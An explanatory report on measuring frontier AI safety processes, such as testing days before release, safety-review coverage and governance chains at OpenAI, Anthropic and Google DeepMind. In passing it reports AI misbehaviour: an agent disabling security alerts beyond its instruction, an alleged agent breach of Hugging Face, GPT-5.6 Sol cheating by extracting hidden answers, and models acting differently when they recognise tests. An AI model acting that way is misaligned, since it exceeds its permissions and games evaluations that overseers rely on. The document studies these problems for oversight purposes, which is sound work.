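# Testing time, completed reviews and overdue fixes as safety indicators for frontier AI launches

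## The stages of a model launch and what can be counted at each

Developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time, promise to test each new model for dangerous abilities, review its risks, fix the faults they find and publish the results before people use it. A process-health indicator is a number showing whether a developer carried out one of these steps on time and in full. The main ones are the days of testing before release, the share of launches with a completed safety review, the number of overdue safety fixes and the lateness of safety documents. An outcome measure records whether harm, or a near miss, occurred.

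Counting the steps in a launch is practical because tests are dated and reviews are signed. Serious harm from a frontier model, by contrast, is rare, and investigators may struggle to trace it to a single decision. But a company can spend a month on tests and learn nothing from them.

For counting purposes, a launch is any event that gives a new group of people, inside or outside the company, access to a new or changed model. One model can therefore have several launches, and a developer that counts only the public one leaves out the others.

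### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a set level of ability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. That version paired levels of ability with safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. All twelve frameworks describe some form of accountability, and nine address when or how often the company will evaluate its models.

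Frameworks now carry some legal weight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own text, though what counts as a violation remains unclear (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Stelling's team, at the research group SaferAI, also scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. The team complains that the commitments are often so vague that outsiders can hardly tell whether a company kept them, which makes kept commitments hard to count.

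An indicator needs a commitment that a company can visibly break. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that its risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", so no record could show a breach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a firmer commitment to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose certain risks well beyond those Anthropic has already analysed in public. Anyone can check whether Anthropic met the deadline if it discloses the date of that determination.

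Companies also change their safety rules. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after a new model, Astra, came near the company's critical threshold for cyber ability. A company's compliance rate may therefore rise from one year to the next because the company improved or because its rules now require less.

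A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives the example of the GPT-6.2 cards, which describe evaluations of whether agents (models that act on their own through software tools) get round explicit denials, hide obstacles from users or exceed their permissions. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models every three to six months, whether or not it has just released anything. Whether a Risk Report is late therefore depends on that schedule rather than on a launch date, as it does for a system card.

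### From training to later updates

During training, a developer saves checkpoints, which are versions of the model at particular points. The later part of training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm rewards success. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers do most of their safety work before the final training run, including modelling how harm could occur and deciding how much risk to tolerate, before they face a release deadline. One could check whether that work is dated earlier than the run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run without structured safety documentation. One could measure the share of such runs that have it. OpenAI also tracks signs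 of misbehaviour across training steps and uses them when deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run, so one could count the warnings that staff examined before training continued.

Testing follows training, or ought to overlap with it. Testers run evaluations, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored results, and red-team the model by trying to provoke bad behaviour. Some work for the developer and others for an external evaluator such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute. The main measure at this stage is the testing window, the time between an evaluator's first usable access and the launch decision. Which checkpoint the testers had also matters. Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators often worked on the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. Campos and colleagues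 propose that developers repeat their evaluations at fixed intervals and whenever the computing power behind the model has grown by a set proportion. With such a schedule, an auditor can count the tests a company skipped.

After testing, the company must decide what the results mean. At OpenAI, staff write a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a dangerous threshold and a Safeguards Report on the protections and the evidence that they work. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders, reviews both reports, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The measure at this stage is review coverage, which is the number of launches with a completed safety review divided by the number that should have had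 one. The denominator is the part most open to dispute, since the company usually decides which launches need a review. The completion date also matters, because a review that ends after the launch decision cannot inform it.

Internal deployment is the stage when the developer's staff and agents may use a model for ordinary work, often with wide access to company systems, long before the public sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, places this stage between research and external deployment, and describes it as a time when the company tests alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and monitors the model's behaviour closely. OpenAI disclosed that one agent, told not to send Slack messages, took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts. At this stage, one can count the days between first internal use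 and the finished alignment test, and the share of internal deployments that the company's monitors cover. Apollo Research gives monitor coverage as an example of a risk factor that depends on a company's procedures as much as on the model.

Many developers give selected customers or testers access to a model before releasing it to everyone. This counts as a staged release if a check precedes each expansion of access, and the natural indicator is the share of expansions with a recorded check. Each check should have new evidence to examine, because a limited release is the first time outside users try the safeguards in their own ways.

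The system card is due at general release. OpenAI has said that it will publish its risk findings with each frontier model, so one can count the days between the release and the document's publication. One can also count the corrective actions still open at launch, which make up the backlog. A corrective action is a recorded fix for a known safety problem, with an owner and a due date. A developer may properly launch with a long backlog if the fixes are not yet due, but overdue fixes are the sign that work has slipped.

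After launch, a model keeps changing through incremental updates, such as further fine-tuning, a new system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message) or a new tool. Campos and colleagues note that better prompts and added tools can raise a model's abilities significantly with no further training, so the earlier tests may no longer describe the product people use. The safety step is a recorded decision on whether to test again, and the number to count is the share of updates that have one. Who makes the decision also matters. Anthropic promises a fresh public analysis when it releases a model that it determines to be significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, so the company itself judges when a new analysis is due.

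Launches do not always follow this order. Staff may be using a checkpoint while testers are still probing it, and evaluators have begun to get involved earlier. For example, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Dated records of who had access to which checkpoint are therefore a better basis for an indicator than stage names.

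### Key risk indicators and key control indicators

Campos and colleagues, also at SaferAI, applied two terms from risk management in other industries to frontier AI. Their scheme starts from a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer undertakes not to exceed. One of their examples is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the risk, and a key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. Each has a threshold. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold, and if they cannot, the developer must halt development until they can.

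Campos and colleagues give a worked example about hacking, which they label fictional. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must keep its security at level 3 on a published scale to hold the annual risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. In theory, the risk tolerance, the model's ability and the strength of protection are linked, so fixing any two determines the third. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot yet establish such links rigorously.

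The other examples are mostly of the same sort. On the risk side, the model's capabilities come first, followed by outside signals such as a growing use of language models in cybercrime. On the control side, the suggested indicators are scores on jailbreak tests (which measure how easily users can trick a model past its safeguards), the number of jailbroken interactions a month, and the percentage of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse-engineer. All of these describe the model, its protections or the world around it. A board that received all of them would still not know whether the hacking test took place on time, or whether anyone read the result before the launch.

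The paper does contain the material for such numbers. Campos and colleagues suggest that each developer keep a risk register with an action plan for each risk that gives timelines and names who is responsible, but they attach no indicator to a missed timeline. They also warn that without independent checks, risk processes can become "purely performative". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) covers planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, but leaves out monitoring, review, recording and reporting to keep the scope manageable. Process-health indicators belong largely to the part it leaves out.

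Companies outside AI often use the term key risk indicator more loosely, for any number they watch because a change in it may mean that risk is rising. Overdue fixes would qualify in that sense. Even in SaferAI's narrower sense, the two kinds of number depend on each other. Suppose two models both score 40% on the hacking tasks, well under the threshold, but testers had four weeks and good tools for the first and two days for the second. The second score is much weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could get the model to do.

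### Structure, process and outcome

Medicine faced the same difficulty. In 1966 Avedis Donabedian, a physician who studied the quality of health care, divided the evidence of quality into structure, process and outcome. Structure is what a hospital has, including its staff, equipment and organisation. Process is what its clinicians do, such as giving a surgical patient an antibiotic at the right time. Outcome is what happens to the patient, such as whether the wound becomes infected. A process measure is good evidence of quality only where someone has shown that the process affects the outcome. Outcomes also depend on much besides care, including how ill the patients were to begin with.

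The division applies fairly well to AI developers. A safety advisory group or a board committee is structure, and so, for the most part, is a written framework. The SaferAI scores therefore measure structure, and Stelling and colleagues themselves caution that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do. A review that ended before the launch decision is process. Anthropic plans to commission an outside review of its own policy roughly once a year, and says the review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

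Outcomes can also be counted, but the counts are hard to interpret. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, he alleges that OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and that this was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested the figure yet. Even an undisputed count would depend on how incidents are defined and how closely the company monitors for them, since better monitoring finds more.

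Safety engineers also distinguish between lagging and leading indicators. A lagging indicator, such as the number of injuries in a factory, records harm after it has happened. A leading indicator changes before the harm, which gives time to act; overdue inspections are a common candidate. Industries that aim for very rare accidents cannot rely on lagging indicators alone. Campos and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's limit on catastrophic failures of less than one in a billion flight hours or, by their conversion, one in 114,155 plane years. No airline could learn whether it meets that standard by waiting for crashes. The problem may be worse for frontier AI, since Stelling and colleagues note that some of its potential harms could be irreversible or global, leaving little chance to learn from the first one.

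A process number is a leading indicator only if its value today predicts later outcomes. This property, called predictive validity, has to be demonstrated rather than assumed. Whether an indicator is leading or lagging also depends on the harm being considered. A monthly count of jailbreaks is a lagging indicator of safeguard failure, but it may be a leading indicator of crimes that people commit with help from a jailbroken model.

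A single number can therefore seem to support three different claims. A dated log of a hacking evaluation shows that the evaluation took place, but not whether it was done well. That depends on the testers' skill, tools and time, and on how the model behaves when it recognises a test. OpenAI describes a study in which models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, which its researchers found somewhat surprising. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking them even though it misjudged how often they would misbehave.

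Showing that risk fell takes still more evidence: that the testers found a fault, that the developer fixed it, and that harm became less likely than it would otherwise have been. Days of testing, review coverage, overdue fixes and late documents should each be judged by which of these claims they can support, and by whether good scores go with lower risk or only with orderly procedure. Apollo Research judged that tests on a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the incident arose much earlier in development. On that view, the breach would have happened even if the developer had run those tests on schedule, with skilled people and weeks to spare.

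## Days of testing before release

Newspapers report days of testing more often than any other process-health indicator. Readers can easily understand a fall from months to days, and a company would find it hard to fake the date it gave a model to an outsider. The testing window ends at the launch decision, but companies seldom publish the date of that decision, so most people count to the release date, which makes the window look longer than it was.

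### Four ways to count

The simplest measure of testing time is calendar days. Working days are fairer, because a week with a holiday may have only three or four of them. A stricter measure starts counting when testers receive the final checkpoint, the version the company intends to release, because earlier versions may behave differently. Tester-days measure effort, so four people working for five days count as 20 tester-days.

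Different ways of counting testing days can give very different totals for the same launch. In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the evaluator METR included a dated log of its access. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and a second on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR to treat the second as final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. METR describes the work as taking two weeks, but the time to the draft, including the first and last days, was 11 days from the first checkpoint, 8 from the second and 4 from the day OpenAI called the second final.

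| Start of the clock | Calendar days to the draft | Weekdays to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November, first checkpoint | 11 | 9 |
| 7 November, the checkpoint that became final | 8 | 6 |
| 11 November, notice that it was final | 4 | 4 |
| 12 November, notice of the bug | 3 | 3 |

METR collected its published results after the bug notice, except where its report clearly refers to an early checkpoint. Most of the evidence therefore dates from the week before the report appeared on 19 November.

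The testing time for GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, can be counted in even more ways. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen with the fullest public list of testing windows, reports that METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July and shared preliminary results on 1 August. METR thus had access for four weeks (20 weekdays) before release and evaluated the model for three (17 weekdays). When a survey asked OpenAI for the longest continuous access it had given any outside evaluator before the release, it chose "two to three weeks". A critic and a company spokesman could therefore quote different figures without either of them lying. If the point of testing is to inform the release decision, the count to 1 August is better, because work done after METR shared its results could hardly have changed much.

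An outside evaluator can also have early access to a model and spend no days testing it directly. OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, but METR chose not to evaluate it directly. OpenAI said METR lacked capacity and was already working on a longer pilot project with the company.

### The windows that companies and evaluators have disclosed

miclchen compiled the list with the help of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, then made spot checks and corrections, and tells readers to go to the original documents for verified information. It is best used as a lead. The entries do quote the system cards and evaluators' reports, so a reader can check them one by one. In the table below, the UK AI Security Institute appears as UK AISI, and CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SecureBio is a group that tests models for biological risks. The weekday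 figures are conversions from the disclosed dates or lengths.

| Model and release | Tester | Disclosed window | Weekdays | Taken from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | most of the work in one week | 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | 5 | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 10 to 15 | miclchen |
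| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks of evaluation, four of access | 17 or 20 | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | less than a week | under 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | "two weeks"; 11 days to the draft report | 9 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | one week, with at least 2 to 3 days of red-teaming | 5 | miclchen |
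| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | one week | 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, 2 to 9 April | 6 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | no length given | unknown | METR (2026) |

The disclosed testing windows cluster around one week, and GPT-5's is the longest. They are weak evidence of a trend because the rows mix testers with different jobs. SecureBio ran a set of biology evaluations on two GPT-5.5 checkpoints. METR tries to judge whether a model could dangerously speed up AI research or survive on its own outside human control, which takes longer.

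The testing window for Claude Opus 4.6 was too short for at least one tester. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, before the release on 5 February. According to the system card as miclchen quotes it, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. A count of external evaluators with access would still have included Apollo.

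A short window may be enough when the testers know the model's predecessor well. METR had evaluated GPT-5 three months before GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged the newer model a low-risk, incremental improvement. But that judgement also relied on OpenAI's statements about how it had trained the model, which METR did not independently verify.

### What non-disclosure does to the sample

The blog list by miclchen includes only models with a published access time, exact or approximate, and miclchen warns that it may not represent the industry. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated index of 15 METR model reports, 12 of which came out of partnerships with developers. The blog list gives METR's access time for six of those 12.

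Unreported testing windows could bias the sample in either direction. Companies have reason not to disclose short windows, while evaluators have reason to mention them because limited time excuses gaps in their work. METR's remark that it did its o3 testing in "only three weeks" reads like such a caveat.

Evaluators also are not always free to publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. The post lists the versions that METR received, including the final checkpoint, but gives no dates. Seven months earlier, METR had published a day-by-day log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Without dates for Sol, readers cannot tell from the post whether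 METR's testing time at OpenAI has changed.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, tries to fill such gaps by asking the companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), it emailed a 35-question survey to nine developers on 20 April, and five replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai. One of the six questions on outside testing before release was about the longest period of continuous access that any external evaluator had received, with five options from under a week to over five weeks. OpenAI, answering for GPT-5.5, and Google DeepMind, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both chose "more than two weeks", which on that scale means no more than three. The published answers show no length for Anthropic or Meta. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

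In the previous edition, recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI gave the same answer for GPT-5. Google DeepMind reported three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its longest testing window seems to have shrunk since then. xAI claimed more than five weeks for Grok 4, the longest of all, but did not name its evaluators. It did not return the 2026 survey.

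The institute admits that it cannot verify what companies tell it. The question also asks for the longest testing window, so a company that gave one evaluator three weeks and five others two days each would appear to allow ample time. For GPT-5.5, the longest window was two to three weeks, but SecureBio had eight days.

If the standard is 20 working days for at least one outside evaluator, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fall short, because three weeks contain only 15 working days, and Z.ai falls short because it had no testing. The survey doesn't show whether the other six developers met the standard, so the total is between zero and six of the nine. That range is too wide to be of much use, but an average over only the companies that answered would hide how much is unknown.

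### The Financial Times report

The claim that OpenAI had cut its testing time comes mainly from one Financial Times article. On 11 April 2025 the newspaper, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Many outlets repeated the story that day and afterwards but added no independent confirmation.

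For comparison, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after about six months of testing. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, a person familiar with the tests said that they had revealed dangerous capabilities only after two months. A one-week test with the same methods would presumably have missed them.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* lists two further complaints. OpenAI had promised to test how much a determined person could get out of a model by training it further on dangerous material, but the newspaper reported that it had done so only for older and weaker models. A former technical employee also objected that the company tested checkpoints instead of the version it released.

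OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required the special tests, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did.

The disclosed testing periods partly support the article. METR had six days to test o1-preview in autumn 2024 and seven for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. For o3, released five days after the article, METR had 15 days by OpenAI's count, which is more than "just days" suggests but far less than six months. METR had longer with GPT-5, though it is unclear whether the bad press had anything to do with it. The six-month figure also needs some care, because OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months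 before launch, but miclchen found no statement of how long each of them had access.

GPT-4o, released on 13 May 2024, raises the same problem. According to Windows Central, a 2024 report described a rushed launch that left the safety team little time, with invitations to the launch party going out before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process", one source said. According to OpenAI's system card, however, outside red-teamers worked on various snapshots of the model from early March until late June, roughly ten weeks before the launch and six weeks after it. Both accounts may be right, since the red-teamers could have spent weeks on unfinished snapshots while the safety team waited for a version close enough to final to test against the company's rules. An indicator that counted testing days from the first red-teamer's access would have rated GPT-4o among the best-tested models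 of its time.

### Twenty business days and thirty calendar days

Two published norms use the same benchmark for testing time, at least 20 business days. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, treats this as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, an evaluation standard from the same year, says it is often necessary for substantially novel systems. The wording of both comes from miclchen's quotations. The words "most" and "often" let a company argue that its case is an exception. The Code also excuses developers from outside evaluation when a model is already proven comparably safe, or when reasonable efforts fail to secure an evaluator.

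None of the evaluations in the table lasted 20 working days. The count for GPT-5 reaches exactly 20 only if one includes every weekday from METR's first access to the day before release, even those after METR had delivered its preliminary results.

Semafor reports that in 2026 the White House made a similar request, asking leading developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release, under a framework for cybersecurity risks that it discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic. Thirty days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, almost the same length as in the European Code. The purpose may differ, because Semafor's columnist thinks the arrangement is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on what is coming. That would make the 30 days a notice period as much as a testing window. The White House does not plan to release the details, so outsiders will struggle to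 tell whether government testers used the time. The request also covers only some of the risks a frontier model poses.

All these norms are tied to release, but a company may use a model internally well before then. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of GPT-5.5 ended after broad internal deployment.

### How many flaws a longer window would find

Why 20 days, and not ten or 60? A simple model helps to show what is at stake. Suppose that testers have the same chance of finding a particular flaw on every working day, and that finding it takes them m days on average. The chance of finding it on any one day is then about 1/m, and the chance of missing it T days in a row is about (1 − 1/m) multiplied by itself T times, which is close to exp(−T/m). The chance that they have found it by day T is therefore

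P = 1 − exp(−T/m).

With m = 40, testers find 12% of such flaws in five working days, 39% in 20 days and 78% in 60 days. They would need 120 working days, close to half a year, to find 95%. On this curve, UK AISI would find 7% in its three days with Claude Opus 4.6, and METR would find about 35% in its 17 days with GPT-5.

The result depends on m, and nobody has published a good estimate of it. The figure of 40 is consistent with the GPT-4 case, since two months contain about 40 working days, but a single observation gives a very imprecise estimate of an average. If the time to discovery follows this curve and one flaw took 40 days to find, the standard 95% confidence interval for m runs from about 11 days to nearly 1,600. A 20-day window would find 84% of the flaws if m were at the low end of that range and about 1% if it were at the high end. The GPT-4 case may also be unrepresentative,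 because people are more likely to remember late, alarming findings.

A developer could do much better with its own records. It would need the date testing began and the date each serious flaw was found, including flaws that users or outsiders found after launch. Without those later discoveries, m would be too low, because the average would leave out flaws that testing missed.

The assumption that all flaws are equally hard to find is also wrong. Suppose that half of them take an average of five days to find and the other half take 200. Five days of testing then finds 33% of the total, 20 days finds 54% and 60 days finds only 63%. After 20 days, about 46 of every 100 flaws remain unfound, and 45 of those are the hard kind. Testing for that long finds almost everything an ordinary user would stumble on, but few of the harder flaws a patient attacker might find, and patient attackers are the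 main concern for the most dangerous abilities.

### More testers, more machines, earlier access

A company with little time for testing can add testers. If they work independently and m is measured in tester-days, k testers have a 1 − exp(−kT/m) chance of finding a given flaw in T days, so four people working for five days do as well as one person working for 20. OpenAI's defence of shorter testing depends on a version of this idea in which machines replace people.

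Some of the work cannot be divided among more people. Testers have to connect their tools, learn how the model behaves and sometimes wait for the developer. METR sent OpenAI its questions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 5 November and received answers to the most critical ones on 10 November, and extra staff could not have sped up those answers. If preparation takes each tester three days, four testers with a five-day window have eight useful tester-days between them and find 18% of the flaws, again with m = 40. One tester with 20 days has 17 useful days and finds 35%, although both arrangements use 20 tester-days in total.

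Testers' work also overlaps, since people with the same training tend to try the same tricks. Microsoft's red team, which is hardly independent of OpenAI given Microsoft's large investment in it, put more than 70 experts on GPT-5 over several weeks. If each had worked for ten days, the formula would implausibly predict that they would find practically every flaw with m = 40.

Automated testing saves human time. In its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 test runs for signs of cheating. It flagged 27, so staff had to review only those by hand for cheating, and they confirmed 14. The same monitor had caught 95% of a set of known cheating cases from other models. The time saved is greatest for kinds of failure that testers have seen before, because they need examples to check the monitor against.

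METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was limited in a different way, by the model's cheating. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it excluded those runs. METR considers none of these figures robust, and running the same tasks for longer would not have shown which one to believe. METR also says that traditional pre-release tests cannot establish that training is not simply teaching models to evade monitoring. That would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which more days of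 testing cannot replace.

Earlier access is the other way to gain time, but it raises the complaint about checkpoints again. Suppose testers have ten working days on an early version and three on the final one, and 80% of the final model's flaws were already present in the early version. With m = 40, they find 24% of the final model's flaws, compared with 28% if they had the final version for all 13 days and 7% if they had only the three days on the final version. Early access is therefore well worth having, and counting days only from the final checkpoint undervalues it. But testers find only 7% of the flaws introduced in the last round of changes.

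OpenAI's statement that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models is important, and evaluators could check it by repeating a sample of their early tests on the final versions and publishing how many of the findings recur. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor fine-tuning changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release, and that the model card did not mention them. The changes may well have been harmless, but the number of testing days doesn't indicate whether they were, because it would have been the same after a major change.

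### Days since the last serious finding

Alternatively, testers could continue until they had gone a set number of days without a serious new discovery, and the company would report the length of that period at launch. Testing time would then depend on the model. Serious discoveries might stop almost at once for a minor revision of a familiar system, but could continue past a fixed deadline for a very unfamiliar one.

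A quiet period, with no new serious findings, is weak evidence that few serious flaws remain unless it is long. If one serious flaw remains and takes 40 days to find on average, testers have a 78% chance of not finding it in ten days. A statistical rule of thumb is that after q days with no events, one can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3/q per day. Ten quiet days are thus compatible with a rate as high as one serious finding every three or four days.

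The measure is also easier to manipulate than a count of testing days. The quiet period grows if testers stop looking, or if a company that wants to ship decides that the latest discovery was not serious. To be worth reporting, it would have to count only days of active testing, with "serious" defined beforehand and preferably judged by the evaluator. It would also have to restart when the model changes or testers gain a stronger tool. Under that rule, METR's quiet period for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max might have restarted on 12 November, when OpenAI reported the bug.

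A quiet period works best on top of a minimum window, for example 20 working days with no serious finding in the last ten. Even that might not have been enough for GPT-4. If its dangerous capabilities appeared only after two months, testing under this rule could have ended before anyone saw them, unless other serious findings had prolonged it.

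## Share of launches with a completed safety review

A long testing window does little good if nobody with the power to stop a launch reads the results. A safety review requires someone to read them and decide whether the launch should go ahead. Review coverage measures how often a company completes such a review, but what a completed review means varies by company, depending on who conducts it and who can overrule it.

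### Who decides and who can overrule

OpenAI has published the most detail about its review process. Its Safety Advisory Group reads the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, then can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or different release conditions. OpenAI wants the group's demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, approves or rejects the group's recommendation and accepts any remaining risk.

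The group cannot delay a launch. Leadership may decide without the group's participation, and it appoints the group's chair and members for one-year terms, which it can renew. Only the board can overrule leadership, by reversing a decision or ordering a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, but it doesn't have to approve a launch beforehand, so a reversal could come after people have started using the model.

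That chain comes from the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, under which the advisory group reviews every deployment in scope. OpenAI has since described the process more loosely. In its governance framework of May 2026, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risk acceptable, drawing on recommendations from the advisory group and outside experts "as available and appropriate". In November, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The word "may" could mean that the group no longer reviews some decisions, or it could be imprecise wording in a blog post.

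Under the versions of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025, staff wrote a capability report. The chief executive then decided whether to go ahead together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, but they did not need the board's consent. These details may have changed, because Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times in 2026. Its periodic Risk Reports cover all its models at once, which makes it harder to count reviews launch by launch.

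The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required a corporate governance body to approve the safety case before the general release of a model that had reached one of the company's critical capability levels. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind has named its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council as examples of such bodies, but has not said which body decides in a given case or who can overrule it.

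At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision below board level, and at Anthropic, the chief executive has shared in that decision. A completed review at either company is therefore evidence that the company considered the risk, but much weaker evidence that anyone independent of its leadership would have accepted the risk.

### What counts as a launch, and as completed

A company can influence its coverage figure most through the denominator, the number of launches that should have had a review. OpenAI's framework covers a new or updated deployment only if it has a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not already address. The company's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. This is a sensible way to use reviewers' time, but launches ruled out of scope also drop out of the calculation, so a company could report 100%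 coverage every quarter while reviewing fewer and fewer of its launches.

Companies are under pressure to narrow the set of launches that require a safety review. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), advances in reasoning allow the company to improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Automated tests can keep up with a faster schedule more easily than a committee can. A company could make any narrowing visible by publishing two figures: the share of in-scope launches with a completed review, and the share of all launches that it judged to be in scope. It is harder to decide which changes to an existing model deserve a new review, but outsiders could at least see how many the company exempted.

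A strict rule would count a review as completed only if the person entitled to decide signed a written decision, after receiving the review body's recommendation, before anyone in the new group got access. A review signed a few days after launch may be just as thorough, but the people who wrote it knew that the model was already out. Reviews with open conditions are harder to classify. Suppose reviewers approve a launch on the condition that engineers first extend a monitoring tool to a new feature, and the company launches with that work half done. The review has been signed, but the released product is less safe than the one the reviewers approved.

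A review is also only as strict as the standard the reviewers apply, and that standard can change. The April 2025 framework contains no safeguard standard for models at the Critical level, the higher of OpenAI's two danger thresholds. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the update was still unfinished on 19 August 2026. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI may well have settled on a standard internally, but the 2025 framework contains none that outsiders could check the review against.

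OpenAI also reserves the right to require weaker safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully and stay more protective than the rival. Two launches a year apart may therefore have quite different levels of protection, although both count equally as having a completed review.

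Approval can also expire. OpenAI's governance framework requires the written justification to include foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. This is useful for keeping statistics, because a review should stop counting as current once one of those conditions occurs. A company could report how many of its models in use have a justification that still holds, separately from how many had one on launch day.

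### Who supplies the count

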